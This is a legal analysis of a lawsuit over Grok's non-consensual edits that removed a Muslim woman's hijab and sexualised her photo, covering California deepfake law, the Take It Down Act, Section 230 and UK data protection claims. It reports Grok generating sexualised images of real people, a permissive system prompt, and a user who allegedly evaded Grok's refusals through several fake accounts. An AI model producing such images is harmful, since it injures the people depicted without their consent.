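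Image tools sometimes remove a woman's hijab when she has asked for a different edit. Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), by a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, reports a test of 25 widely used paid tools for making images and professional headshots. Given photographs of women in hijabs, 22 of the tools replaced the scarf with generated hair, and the other three gave inconsistent results, some with a distorted or partial scarf. A woman who pays for a tidier portrait hasn't agreed to have her hijab removed. But she sees the result before anyone else does and can discard it, so the harm is much smaller than the harm Al-Khatahtbeh alleges, most of which depends on publication.

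Editing a scarf worn only for warmth out of a stranger's photograph removes a covering she chose, without her consent, but does her little or no harm. So the absence of consent can't be enough by itself to make an edit harmful. The covering also has to be something she wears to stay covered or to show who she is. The Australian Act requires that she wear it consistently in public for religious or cultural reasons. Software can't determine this about a stranger, and a hijab and a warm scarf may look alike in a winter photograph. A cautious company would refuse both edits, with little inconvenience to anyone.

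The same reasoning covers a Sikh man's turban. Observant Sikhs keep their hair uncut and many cover it in public, so an edit that bares his head harms him in much the same way that unveiling harms a Muslim woman. A nun's habit marks her vows more than it hides her hair, which some orders let show, so removing it misrepresents who she is more than it exposes her. Reporters have got mainstream chatbots to remove both turbans and habits. These cases count against the complaint that Muslims are asking for a special rule.

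The definition assumes that the woman chose her covering, so it fits political art about compulsory veiling less well. In Iran the law requires women to cover their hair, and some have taken off their scarves in public as a protest. An artist who depicts an invented Iranian woman with her hair loose wrongs no one. An artist who shows a ruler in the veil he imposes probably wrongs no one either, and satire of the powerful has strong legal protection in the United States. But if an artist removes the scarf from a street photograph of a real, recognisable woman, the authorities might take the picture as evidence against her. She may not have chosen to wear the scarf, but the artist should still ask her first, even if they both oppose compulsory veiling.

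Odoul's caption implied that he, too, was showing a woman her freedom. He had no evidence that anyone had forced her to cover up, and if someone had, a stranger's edit would not have made her any freer.

### Belief and consent

Critics of a rule against digital unveiling can object that it ties the harm to the victim's beliefs. A devout Muslim might be mortified by a fake picture of himself drinking beer, and a strict vegetarian by one of herself eating steak. An atheist who left a religious family might hate to see herself in a headscarf. If the law protected people according to what they hold sacred, nobody could know in advance which edits were forbidden, and believers would get more control over pictures than other people have.

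The usual reply is that the test is whether the woman consented. Anyone can see that she covered her hair and did not agree to a picture without the covering, even if they don't share or understand her beliefs. Gemini, Google's chatbot, initially gave a similar reason when it refused to remove a woman's hijab in a test image. Beliefs about nudity also vary. Some people sunbathe naked on public beaches, but the law still protects everyone else from fabricated nudes.

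This reply is stronger because a hijab is visible. A user who asks for a headscarf to be removed from a photograph must have noticed it, whereas a stranger can't tell from a photograph that someone avoids alcohol or meat. The problem of fair warning is therefore much smaller for religious beliefs expressed through dress than for most other beliefs.

But the example of the warm scarf shows that neither consent nor visibility fully explains the harm. People often alter pictures of others without permission, by cropping out a hat or drawing on a moustache, and few would want a court to punish that. Courts also have to judge how serious an alteration is, which depends partly on what the covering means to the person wearing it. The Australian approach of looking at the wearer's habits seems the best available, because a court can establish from photographs and witnesses that a woman always covers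 her hair in public without deciding whether Islam requires it. This approach would leave out a woman who wears the hijab only on some days, though she might be just as upset.

For Al-Khatahtbeh, the evidence should be easy to find, since she has written and spoken about her hijab for years. It is harder to say what the companies knew. The users who named the hijab in their prompts knew it was there, but only xAI's records and staff can show whether anyone at the company had thought about such edits before January.

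## Whether the images are sexually explicit under California law

Al-Khatahtbeh's first claim depends mainly on which parts of her body the pictures show, rather than on how badly the unveiling hurt her. It rests on section 1708.86 of the California Civil Code, which lets people sue over realistic fake pornography of themselves. California created this right in 2019. Privacy claims over deepfakes have often failed because the pictures are synthetic, according to two lawyers writing in the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper.

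The legislature rewrote the section in 2025 with AB 621. The governor signed the bill on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Al-Khatahtbeh posted her selfie the day the bill took effect, so the new version should cover every edit of the photo.

The timing helps her a good deal, because someone whose photograph Grok edited on 31 December would probably have to rely on the old version of the section. *Deepfake pornography* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, shows the old wording beside the new. The old section covered part of an "audiovisual work" in which a person appeared to give a "performance", which suggests a film and fits a doctored selfie badly. The new one covers any "visual or audiovisual work", including an image. It also raises the maximum awards by two-thirds and adds a claim against anyone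 who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids a violation.

### Five kinds of edit

The final text of the California Legislature's bill, *Deepfake pornography* (2025), requires that someone created or substantially altered the picture through "digitization". The bill defines this as a process that realistically depicts nude body parts as the person's own, or shows the person in sexual conduct that never happened. The body parts can be computer-generated, so it doesn't matter that Grok generated them. The word "realistically" probably excludes cartoons and crude collages.

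The picture must also be sexually explicit, which means that it shows the person "in the nude or appearing to engage in, or being subjected to, sexual conduct". The section defines "nude" as "visible genitals, pubic area, anus, or a female's postpubescent nipple or areola". Five kinds of edit come out like this:

| What the picture shows | Sexually explicit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hijab removed, body clothed | No | Hair is not on the list of body parts |
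| Bikini | No, in the ordinary case | The fabric covers every listed body part |
| Lingerie | Depends on the fabric | Opaque lingerie is like a bikini, and sheer lingerie is like see-through clothing |
| See-through clothing | Arguable | A listed body part may be "visible" through the fabric |
| Nudity | Yes, if a listed body part is visible | A bare back or bare buttocks would not be enough |

Section 1708.86 has no general category for revealing or humiliating pictures, though such pictures can do serious harm. Much of the public anger at Grok was about pictures that put people in bikinis. The lead plaintiff in the January class action says Grok put her in a revealing one. According to Bloomberg Government, she alleges that the picture stayed up for three days and that she missed work while trying to get it removed.

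California's demand to xAI leaves open whether images of people in bikinis are sexually explicit under section 1708.86. On 16 January the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited that section when he told the company to stop creating and disclosing "digitized sexually explicit material" without consent. He took the wording of his demands from the section and called the reported material "potentially illegal", so he evidently thought the section could apply to xAI. His press release, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), also mentions Bouchaud's finding about people in minimal clothing, but only as background.

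See-through clothing is the hardest case. If a nipple shows through thin fabric, it is visible in the ordinary sense of the word. A defendant would reply that a woman wearing clothes isn't "in the nude". It could also point to the neighbouring section 1708.85, on real intimate photographs, which expressly includes body parts visible through less than opaque clothing, and argue that the legislature could have used the same words for deepfakes if it had wanted the same result. The plaintiff's reading still seems slightly better, because the legislature defined nudity by what a viewer can see, without requiring that the person be undressed. But the body part would have to be visible in the image, so a tight dress that only suggests the body underneath wouldn't qualify.

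A picture of a fully dressed person can also qualify if it shows sexual conduct. Such conduct includes intercourse, masturbation, ejaculation onto the person's body and "sadomasochistic abuse". The section doesn't define the last term, but it would be a stretch to argue that it covers the slur on Al-Khatahtbeh's forehead as a form of sexual degradation. New York's criminal law, for example, has long used the same phrase for whipping, torture or physical restraint, and writing on a face is none of those.

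It is unclear whether any of the pictures of Al-Khatahtbeh meets the test. Bot Mutiny describes one version with her hijab and original outfit removed, which could mean she was shown naked or in a bikini instead of a fur coat. Grok was also usually refusing to make nude images at the time. Her lawyers call the pictures sexually explicit in the complaint, but the court doesn't have to accept that legal label. If the pictures show her only in bikinis and opaque lingerie, the first claim will probably fail regardless of who made them.

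### Whether the unveiling was part of the sexualisation

Her lawyers argue that the unveiling was part of the sexualisation, which is a plausible description of what happened. A user who asks Grok to take off a Muslim woman's headscarf along with her clothes may want the picture because she normally covers herself.

The argument is much weaker as a reading of section 1708.86, because the definition depends on a list of body parts and sexual acts, not on what an edit means or why someone wanted it. California's legislators left out religious dress, which Australia's chose to include.

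Her lawyers could find some support in the bill's history, where the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the problem as the use of software to portray people "in various states of undress". For a woman who always covers her hair in public, an uncovered head is arguably a state of undress, and courts often read protective laws broadly. But the bill's author said she was targeting websites that make "fake nude images of real people", and a judge is unlikely to use a committee's summary to widen a definition this specific.

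The argument works better for a picture that already qualifies as sexually explicit. If a picture showed Al-Khatahtbeh both naked and unveiled, the nudity would let her sue and seek compensation for the distress its publication caused her. Some of that distress would come from the missing hijab, and a company would find it hard to persuade a jury to exclude it. The unveiling could also justify a larger award within the range the statute allows.

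Appearing in the same thread as a nude picture does little to make a picture that removes only the hijab sexually explicit under the statute. The statute covers "any portion" of a work that shows nudity or sexual conduct, so the clothed picture would not be an explicit portion even if a court treated the whole thread as one work.

### Disclosure, consent and knowledge

The remaining elements look easier for her to prove. To "disclose" a picture means to "publish, make available, or distribute to the public", and Grok's account posted its results in a public thread. The words "make available" also help her with the posts she says stayed up after she reported them, because hiding a post from her alone would not have ended the disclosure. A nude that Grok shows only to the user who asked for it falls outside these claims unless someone publishes it. Minnesota has gone further by banning AI nudification,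 but an appeals court has paused the ban while xAI appeals.

Consent requires a signed, plain-language agreement that generally describes the explicit material and the work that will include it. The person can usually withdraw consent within three business days of signing. Posting a selfie does not meet these requirements. Al-Khatahtbeh had an account on X, but a social network's general terms of service are unlikely to contain such a description.

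She must also show that the defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, that she hadn't consented. "Should have known" doesn't require actual knowledge, so xAI wouldn't have a complete defense if it said that software handled the replies and no employee had heard of her. A company that lets strangers edit other people's photographs without ever asking for a signed agreement has little reason to assume that the person pictured has consented. From about 2 January, when she says she reported the images, the companies would have had direct notice.

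Even if the companies knew of Al-Khatahtbeh's refusal, the section also requires that they disclosed the material intentionally, and they could argue that an automatic post was the user's decision. If a court decides that the users made the images, she has alternatives. The section also covers a company that intentionally discloses explicit material it did not create. Before AB 621, such a company had to know that the person hadn't consented, but now it is enough that it should have known. She could also bring the new claim for facilitating or aiding a violation. The California section expressly exempts conduct that Section 230 protects, so none of these claims can override that federal law.

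Under AB 621, a court must presume that the owner of a "deepfake pornography service" knew the person depicted did not consent, unless the owner produces that person's written agreement. Al-Khatahtbeh probably can't use this rule, because the service's primary purpose must be to create sexually explicit deepfakes, and Grok is a general chatbot. She could argue that the relevant service is the image feature alone, but the estimates that half or more of its output was sexualised include images of people in swimwear and underwear, which may not count as sexually explicit.

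The first draft of the bill would have helped Al-Khatahtbeh's case more. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that draft, *Deepfake pornography* (2025), the stricter rule applied to any service that creates such material and did not mention the service's primary purpose. Grok could have met that definition by producing nudes of real people, even if that was not its main purpose.

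The section has exceptions for matters of legitimate public concern, political or newsworthy works and constitutionally protected commentary. A picture isn't newsworthy merely because it shows a public figure, which helps Al-Khatahtbeh because she has run for Congress. A disclaimer that the person took no part in making the picture is not a defense. Al-Khatahtbeh sued less than eleven months after discovering the images, within the three-year limit.

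### The Take It Down Act

The federal Take It Down Act doesn't cover the pictures that California's definition leaves out. It applies to an "intimate visual depiction", which means a picture of an identifiable person's uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or, for a female past puberty, nipple. Pictures of sexually explicit conduct and some pictures of sexual fluids also count. A picture made by software counts only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real one.

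Section 1708.86 and the federal Act therefore both cover realistic nude images, but not images of a clothed woman without her hijab or of women in ordinary bikinis or opaque lingerie. Images of see-through clothing are harder to bring under the federal Act than under section 1708.86, because a body part can be visible through fabric without being uncovered.

The Act has criminal provisions and removal provisions. Since 19 May 2025, it has been a federal crime to knowingly publish such a picture of an adult without consent, if certain other conditions are met. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Baldocchi explains in the law review article *Defective by Design* that the Act gives victims no civil damages. In January 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the individuals responsible and seek $150,000 to $250,000 in damages.

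The removal part requires platforms that carry users' content to take down an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Congress gave platforms a year to prepare, so this duty began on 19 May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces it.

Al-Khatahtbeh reported her pictures about four and a half months before the 48-hour rule took effect. That may be why her complaint, as Bot Mutiny describes it, treats removal within 48 hours as an industry standard that xAI ignored rather than a federal duty that X broke. The Act could still help her show what a careful company would have done, because Congress had set the 48-hour limit seven months before her reports. But the limit covers only intimate pictures, so it is little help in showing how fast X should have removed the others.

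If a nude picture of her was still up on 19 May, a new request would have started the Act's 48-hour deadline. The public accounts of her case don't mention such a request. Her proposed injunction would give the companies 72 hours from written notice, a day longer than the Act allows, but it would let her ask the court to enforce the order without waiting for the Federal Trade Commission to act.

### What five images could be worth

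If she wins under section 1708.86, Al-Khatahtbeh can choose between compensation for her actual losses, including emotional distress, and statutory damages within a range set by law. She claims statutory damages of $1,500 to $50,000 per violation, and up to $250,000 because she says the companies acted with malice.

The amounts are right, but the part of the section that applies to her doesn't use "per violation". That phrase applies to the penalties public prosecutors can seek, which are $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 with malice. A victim receives one award "for all unauthorized acts involved in the action, with respect to any one work". If Grok posted the same picture ten times, she should get only one award for it.

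The section doesn't define "work". Each finished image most naturally counts as one, since the definition of explicit material treats an image as a kind of visual work. The companies could argue instead that the work is her original selfie, which Grok altered several times.

California's wording on damages closely follows American copyright law, under which a court also makes one award per work. Even California's old maximums of $30,000 and $150,000 matched those in copyright law. The federal appeals court that covers California has ruled in a copyright case that each episode of a television series is a separate work. By that reasoning, five different pictures should be five works even though all came from one selfie, but a court could decide that edits of a single photograph are more closely related than episodes are.

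The table below shows the possible totals for five sexually explicit images. The count by act assumes that Grok posted each image twice and that each posting is a separate act.

| What the court counts | Number of awards | Range without malice | Maximum with malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original photograph, as one work | 1 | $1,500 to $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Each finished image, as a work | 5 | $7,500 to $250,000 | $1,250,000 |
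| Each act of posting | 10 | $15,000 to $500,000 | $2,500,000 |

Proving malice would raise the maximum statutory damages but not the minimum. Al-Khatahtbeh must show that the companies intended to harm her, or that they behaved despicably while knowingly disregarding her rights. The second requires that they knew of the probable harm and deliberately failed to avoid it. Her best evidence may concern the period after she reported the pictures. Bonta's letter of 16 January also helps her with any explicit picture that stayed up after that date, because xAI could hardly claim by then not to know about the general problem.

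She can also ask for punitive damages, reasonable attorney's fees and any money the companies made from the pictures. They probably made very little from a few free edits. The attorney's fees could be worth more to her than the statutory damages, since a lawsuit against a company this size can easily cost more than $50,000.

These totals shrink if some of the five images don't qualify. If four show bikinis and one shows nudity, she would get a single award when counting by image, of $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 if there was malice. If all five show bikinis, she can't recover anything under section 1708.86.

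## Who made the images, the users or the company

Even if some of the pictures are sexually explicit, Section 230 could stop Al-Khatahtbeh from collecting anything for them. It could also defeat her other six claims, because it overrides conflicting state law. Whether it protects the companies depends mainly on who created the pictures. Neither company is known to have answered her complaint, so their arguments have to come from xAI's filings in other cases and from older court decisions.

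### The text of Section 230

The central sentence of Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Brown (2026) gives an example in *Does Section 230 Protect AI?*: if Brown defames someone on Facebook, Brown is responsible, not Meta.

The law defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. A service is therefore immune only for content that came from someone else. The same content can have several providers, so a website that helped create a post isn't immune just because a user helped too.

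In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, set out three conditions for immunity. The defendant must provide an interactive computer service, the claim must treat it as a publisher or speaker, and the content must come from somebody else. X is plainly such a service, and Grok probably is too. Al-Khatahtbeh's claims about how the companies designed Grok may not treat them as publishers. On her other claims, the dispute is likely to be about whether the pictures came from somebody other than the companies.

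### Why she says there is no immunity

Bot Mutiny describes her central argument as being that Grok, not the users, produced the material. Set out step by step, it runs like this:

1. "A user prompt is a request for material; it is not the material itself."
2. When the strangers wrote their prompts, the picture in front of them was Al-Khatahtbeh's own selfie, and nothing about it was unlawful.
3. Grok generated the altered pictures and its account posted them. In the words of the complaint, "Defendants themselves generated the material".
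4. A company is responsible for what its software generates and posts automatically.
5. Anyone responsible even in part for creating content is a provider of it.
6. The pictures therefore did not come from "another" provider, and the companies have no immunity for them.

Her lawyers state the first and third steps outright. The others come from the facts and the statute, or are premises the argument needs.

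The first step is hard to deny, because a user who asks Grok for a picture types only a request, whereas a user who posts a libel on Facebook types the libel itself. The request may be nasty or even illegal, but Al-Khatahtbeh isn't suing over the requests.

xAI could resist the fourth step by saying that no employee chose to make these pictures. That seems weak, because the definition covers any "person or entity", and online companies do nearly everything through software. The fifth step gives her more trouble. Courts have never taken "in part" quite literally, because a forum that supplies a text box and a typeface has played some part in every post. They needed a way to separate that kind of help from real authorship.

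### xAI's suit against Terry Harwood

xAI gave its own account of who is responsible when it sued one of its users. On 14 July 2026 it took Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old South Carolina man, to federal court in Texas. It accuses him of using Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexual images of children and adults. Harwood separately faces criminal charges in South Carolina, and he had not publicly responded to the suit when The Next Web reported it.

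In its complaint, xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", as quoted in Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026). The complaint opens with a screenshot of a January post in which Musk, like X in its first formal response, equated prompting with uploading. Much of xAI's legal position depends on that comparison. Section 230 plainly protects a website that displays a file uploaded by a user, so if prompting Grok is the same as uploading, it protects xAI too.

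In its lawsuit against Harwood, a Grok user, xAI alleges that he opened several accounts under false identities and, when Grok refused his requests, kept changing them to get past its safeguards. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* quotes the company's rules, which forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons". xAI is seeking damages and a declaration that Harwood broke its terms. *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* (Maruf, 2026) quotes its allegation that he exposed the company to "significant legal risk and reputational damage".

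xAI also wants Harwood to cover its costs if his alleged victims sue. Its terms require users to pay for claims arising from "your User Content or Outputs". The word "your" suggests that xAI regards Grok's pictures as belonging to the user. But the clause also separates what a user supplies from what Grok returns, which is the distinction Al-Khatahtbeh's lawyers want a court to draw. She never agreed to those terms, so they can't decide her rights in any case. Nor does the clause amount to an admission that xAI could be liable, since companies routinely ask customers to cover legal costs, including the costs of cases the company wins.

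Harwood's alleged conduct is very different from what strangers did under Al-Khatahtbeh's selfie. Jess Miers, a lawyer who has defended Section 230 protection for AI, told Reason magazine that it is "hard to justify holding companies liable" when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. The strangers made their requests in public, and Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that Grok simply posted what they asked for. Tech Brew compares the Harwood suit with one Microsoft brought in 2024 against a group it accused of stealing access credentials and hacking an image generator, though there is no evidence that Harwood hacked Grok.

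The strongest version of xAI's defence is that the user was responsible for the image, whether or not that user was devious. A stranger chose Al-Khatahtbeh, the photograph and what to change, and Grok would have changed the colour of her coat in the same way. On this view, whatever made the result unlawful was the stranger's idea, and the software had no purpose of its own. Miers argues more generally that a model's output depends "entirely" on its users' instructions and that users should therefore be liable. According to GZERO Media, she conceded that this would be hard to prove in court, partly because companies would have to explain to judges how the technology works.

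### The material contribution test

Federal courts in California decide such disputes with a test from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a 2008 Ninth Circuit case. Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who needed one. It made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and say which of these they would accept in a housemate. It then used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. Housing groups said this was illegal discrimination.

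The court held that a website helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Roommates.com had done so by requiring users to answer the questions and filtering by their answers, so it had no immunity for either. It kept its immunity for a comment box in which users could write what they liked, even though some wrote discriminatory things. The company still won the case in 2012, when the same court ruled that the housing laws didn't apply to choosing a housemate.

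The judges contrasted the questionnaire with what they called neutral tools, which is presumably where xAI got the phrase. If someone uses an ordinary search engine to look for a white roommate, the search engine has not contributed to the discrimination. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of a social network's group recommendations and notifications in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019). In *Goddard v. Google* (2009), a federal trial judge in California wrote that a company doesn't lose immunity just because it knows people use its neutral tool for illegal purposes. So if Grok is a neutral tool, xAI won't lose its immunity because of the warnings it received in 2025.

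An older decision, *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com* (2003), may help xAI more. A stranger set up a fake dating profile of an actress, partly by choosing from answers the website had written in advance, some of them sexually suggestive. The Ninth Circuit held that the website was immune because the user had made the selection. xAI could argue that a prompt is also a selection, from everything Grok can draw. But the person who made the fake profile could read each answer before choosing it. Someone who tagged Grok on X saw the finished picture only once Grok's account had posted it publicly, so it is harder to say that the user controlled the result.

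In *Roommates.com*, the judges said that a website could correct the spelling in a user's message and keep its immunity, but that it would be responsible for the libel if it deleted the word "not" from a message saying that a named person did not steal an artwork. This is a good example for Al-Khatahtbeh's lawyers, because Grok similarly turned an innocent selfie into a harmful picture. xAI would reply that the editor in the example acted without being asked, whereas strangers asked Grok for the change. That is a real difference, but an editor who deleted "not" at a reader's request would still have helped to write the libel.

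The test concerns what makes the content unlawful, so the answer can vary from picture to picture. A nude is unlawful because of the body parts it shows, and Grok supplied those. For Al-Khatahtbeh's negligence claims over a picture in which Grok removed only the hijab, the harmful part is the uncovered hair, which Grok also supplied. xAI has a better case on the slur on her forehead. If a user typed the slur and Grok copied it onto the photograph, the most offensive part came from the user.

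Her account seems to fit the test better than xAI's. A neutral tool usually finds, sorts or displays something a user has already expressed. Grok instead turned a sentence into a realistic photograph, and much of the harm from such a picture comes from its realism.

### From photo-editing software to a commissioned artist

Suppose someone uses photo-editing software on their own computer to paint hair over a woman's hijab. That person, not the software company, has made the picture. They can see each change and decide whether to publish the result. But many of these programs can now generate the hair themselves, so we can't decide who is responsible for a picture just from the fact that software invented part of it. It seems to matter just as much that the software company has no part in publishing the picture.

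A search engine mostly publishes other people's words. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man complained that a Google excerpt put his name next to words about a child sex offence. He had nothing to do with the offence, but the page Google excerpted happened to list two unrelated court cases side by side. A federal appeals court held that Google was immune because it had shortened someone else's text without contributing anything of substance. An AI-written summary might be treated differently. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns companies that a summary of users' reviews may count as new content.

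A website that displays an uploaded picture is much like a print shop that reproduces a customer's file, though Section 230 doesn't cover the shop because it applies to online services. Grok came closest to this with the slur, if a user supplied the exact word. For the other pictures, users had no file to supply, only a description of the picture they wanted.

That makes Grok more like an artist who takes commissions. If a customer asks an artist to paint a real woman without her hijab, and the artist does so and hangs the painting in the gallery window, both are to blame, but the artist is still the one who painted it. The law professor Eric Goldman has suggested, in a passage Reason quotes, that courts might treat a model and its user as "some kind of co-creators". That would be bad for xAI, because a co-creator is responsible "in part".

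When Grok follows a prompt exactly, xAI's best answer to the comparison with a commissioned artist is that an artist understands the commission and can refuse it, whereas Grok only processes instructions. But immunity under Section 230 depends on whether xAI, rather than Grok, is responsible for the images. xAI trained the model, decided what it would refuse and let it reply automatically. Roommates.com was denied immunity for parts of its site even though no one there considered each user's answers. It may be unfair to expect a company to read thousands of prompts an hour, but that argument is about how careful the company had to be, so it belongs to the negligence claims.

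If Grok adds something that nobody asked for, xAI can't attribute it to a user. The addition matters only if it makes a lawful picture unlawful, though. A different background wouldn't do that, but a nude body would if the prompt had asked only for a swimsuit.

### Jess Asato's claim in London

Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, alleges that Grok added content users had not requested. On 6 January 2026 she publicly condemned the use of AI to strip women in images. From about 11 January, users prompted Grok for sexualised images of her. She posted the next day that she had not consented. One resulting video, based on a television interview she had given, showed her being assaulted. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), her lawyers say the unrequested elements in the video included a detail involving her clothing.

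Asato sued X.AI LLC in the High Court in London in June 2026. In a statement reported by Reuters, she said Grok's "ability is not an accident, nor misuse, it is a design choice." Her lawyer, Ravi Naik, described the case as one of the first to test liability for the design of an AI system.

Asato is suing for misuse of private information and for breaches of British data protection law. That law requires a lawful reason for using someone's personal data and puts extra limits on sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life. It also gives people a right to object and obliges companies to build protection into their products. These duties fall mainly on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data. Asato says xAI was the controller both when it designed, trained and instructed Grok and when it published the images.

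Britain has no immunity as broad as Section 230, so she doesn't have to show that xAI was the author of the images in the American sense. xAI could still argue that its users decided what to do with her picture. But data protection law allows for joint controllers, so xAI might still share responsibility with those users.

Much of her case concerns Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI gives the chatbot before any user writes to it. xAI has published versions of these instructions online. Her lawyers allege that xAI instructed Grok that it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and should "assume good intent", and that Grok therefore processed requests that other chatbots would have refused. They also allege that xAI had weakened earlier safety filters, and that around 9 January it moved "spicy mode" behind a paid subscription instead of removing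 it.

Asato wants damages, including aggravated damages, and a declaration that what happened to her was unlawful. In July she announced that she was also seeking a compliance order. It would require xAI to delete every copy of the images and take "effective and permanent technical measures" against new ones, and would bar the company from training Grok on her data. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told the House of Commons in June that he was "100% behind" her. xAI had not filed a defence by late July.

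A London judgment wouldn't bind a court in California, but Asato's evidence could be useful there. If the same instructions were in force in the first days of January, they also applied to the prompts about Al-Khatahtbeh, and no user wrote them. The instructions alone may not be enough, because a website doesn't become the author of what people post by permitting adult material. Better evidence would be a picture in which Grok added something the user hadn't requested, but the public accounts of Al-Khatahtbeh's complaint don't mention one. Her lawyers may be able to look for such additions by comparing each prompt with the resulting picture, since the strangers made their requests in public replies.

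### Court rulings on generative AI

No court has decided in a reported ruling whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's picture of a real person. In August 2026 Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises companies, said courts had yet to settle the wider question of whether it covers generative AI features. Legal experts told Fortune (2025) that it was unclear whether the immunity covered AI-generated content, and unlikely in some cases. Baldocchi goes further than the court decisions do by writing that platforms offering generative AI receive protection under Section 230, and presents design defect as a way around it.

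The two closest decisions come from the federal district where Al-Khatahtbeh filed, and both concern advertisements on Meta's platforms. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued over scam advertisements that used his likeness. *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026) also involved Meta's tools for advertisers. In each case the court treated it as a question of fact whether Meta had only published an advertiser's material or had contributed enough to it to lose immunity. In *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies*, Baran, Kim and Halberstadter (2026) expect the ruling to help people suing platforms that give advertisers generative AI tools.

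These decisions are encouraging for Al-Khatahtbeh, although they don't bind the judge in her case. A judge who sees a question of fact normally can't dismiss the claim at the start, so Al-Khatahtbeh would get the chance to obtain xAI's records. Her facts also look stronger than those in the Meta cases, because an advertiser typically gives Meta a message to improve, whereas the strangers gave Grok no picture of their own.

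A federal appeals court in Philadelphia went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), holding that TikTok had no immunity for recommending a dangerous video to a child, even though a user had made the video. If a recommendation is the company's own speech, a picture generated by the company's software must be too. But the decision does not bind courts in California, and *Dyroff* reached the opposite result on recommendations.

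Senator Ron Wyden and former congressman Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it doesn't protect generative AI. Although judges give limited weight to what legislators say years after passing a law, and neither man could have had a chatbot in mind in 1996, their view fits the statute's text.

Courts may answer this question first in other people's cases against xAI. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, makes this point about a suit brought in California by three Tennessee teenagers. A class action by women in California is also going ahead after a judge refused to pause it or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

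xAI's arguments in those cases will have to fit with what it says elsewhere. It is challenging Minnesota's ban on nudification partly on free speech grounds. If it claims Grok's pictures as its own speech there, it will find it harder to say in California that they are entirely someone else's. The state's reply, in the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), is that the speech rights at stake belong to the users. That is awkward for Al-Khatahtbeh, since it is close to what xAI would need to show against her. But the same brief also asserts that xAI can adjust its tool to avoid the banned images, which hardly suggests that users control it.

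### X Corp. as the host

X Corp. has a better claim to immunity than xAI. It runs the network on which the pictures appeared, and Section 230 most clearly protects hosting other people's posts. X Corp. can also accept nearly everything Al-Khatahtbeh says about Grok and still claim immunity, because if xAI made the pictures, they came from "another" content provider, a separate company. The two companies were under common ownership by January 2026, but that alone doesn't make them a single provider.

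X Corp. is likely to use the defence, since it has relied on Section 230 before. In *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a federal judge in California held that the company was immune from claims over a suspended account, even if an AI system had chosen which account to suspend (Morrison Foerster, 2025). X Corp. also asked a court to declare that Section 230 overrode a Minnesota law on election deepfakes, but the judge ruled that the company lacked standing to raise that claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

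Reporting the pictures probably didn't remove X Corp.'s immunity. In *Zeran v. America Online*, the 1997 case that Fortune mentions, the court held that a service keeps its immunity even after a victim reports a harmful post. *Barnes v. Yahoo* is more similar to this case. A woman's former boyfriend had put nude photographs of her on fake profiles, and Yahoo promised to deal with them but didn't. The Ninth Circuit rejected her claim for negligent undertaking, because deciding whether to remove a post is part of publishing, but it allowed her to argue that Yahoo had broken a promise. Al-Khatahtbeh's fifth claim is for negligent undertaking, and she has no separate claim for a broken promise.

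Al-Khatahtbeh may do better if she focuses on how the reporting system worked. In *Doe v. Twitter*, the case in which Nappi had worked on a brief, the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2025 that Section 230 barred most claims over sexual images of two boys, including claims that Twitter had failed to remove them. But it allowed a claim that Twitter had designed its reporting tool badly. Al-Khatahtbeh could try a similar argument about a system that hid posts from the person who reported them but left them visible to everyone else. X Corp. would probably answer that hiding a post is an ordinary decision about how to display it.

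The more ambitious argument is that X Corp. helped make the pictures. Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that it built Grok into the network as its own product feature. X itself announced in January who could use the image tool and which edits it would block, which gives this some support. But a company can control access to a tool without creating what the tool produces. The allegation would be much stronger if X Corp. designed the system that sent users' replies to Grok and posted the results without anyone checking them. It would also help to know which company ran the Grok account, since her lawyers refer only to "Defendants" in the passage about who generated and posted the pictures.

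## Whether Grok was defectively designed

Even if Al-Khatahtbeh's case gets past Section 230, to win on her product and negligence claims she would have to prove that the companies built or ran Grok badly, and show that the law allows damages for the kind of harm she suffered. These claims matter most for any picture in which Grok removed only her hijab, because section 1708.86 almost certainly doesn't cover it.

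### Whether Grok is a product

Product liability law developed around objects that injure people, such as the exploding soda bottle described in Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads*. The injured person can claim that that particular bottle was faulty, that the design was dangerous, or that the maker failed to warn of a risk. Al-Khatahtbeh alleges a dangerous design and a failure to warn, but not a one-off fault, since on her account Grok was working as xAI had built it.

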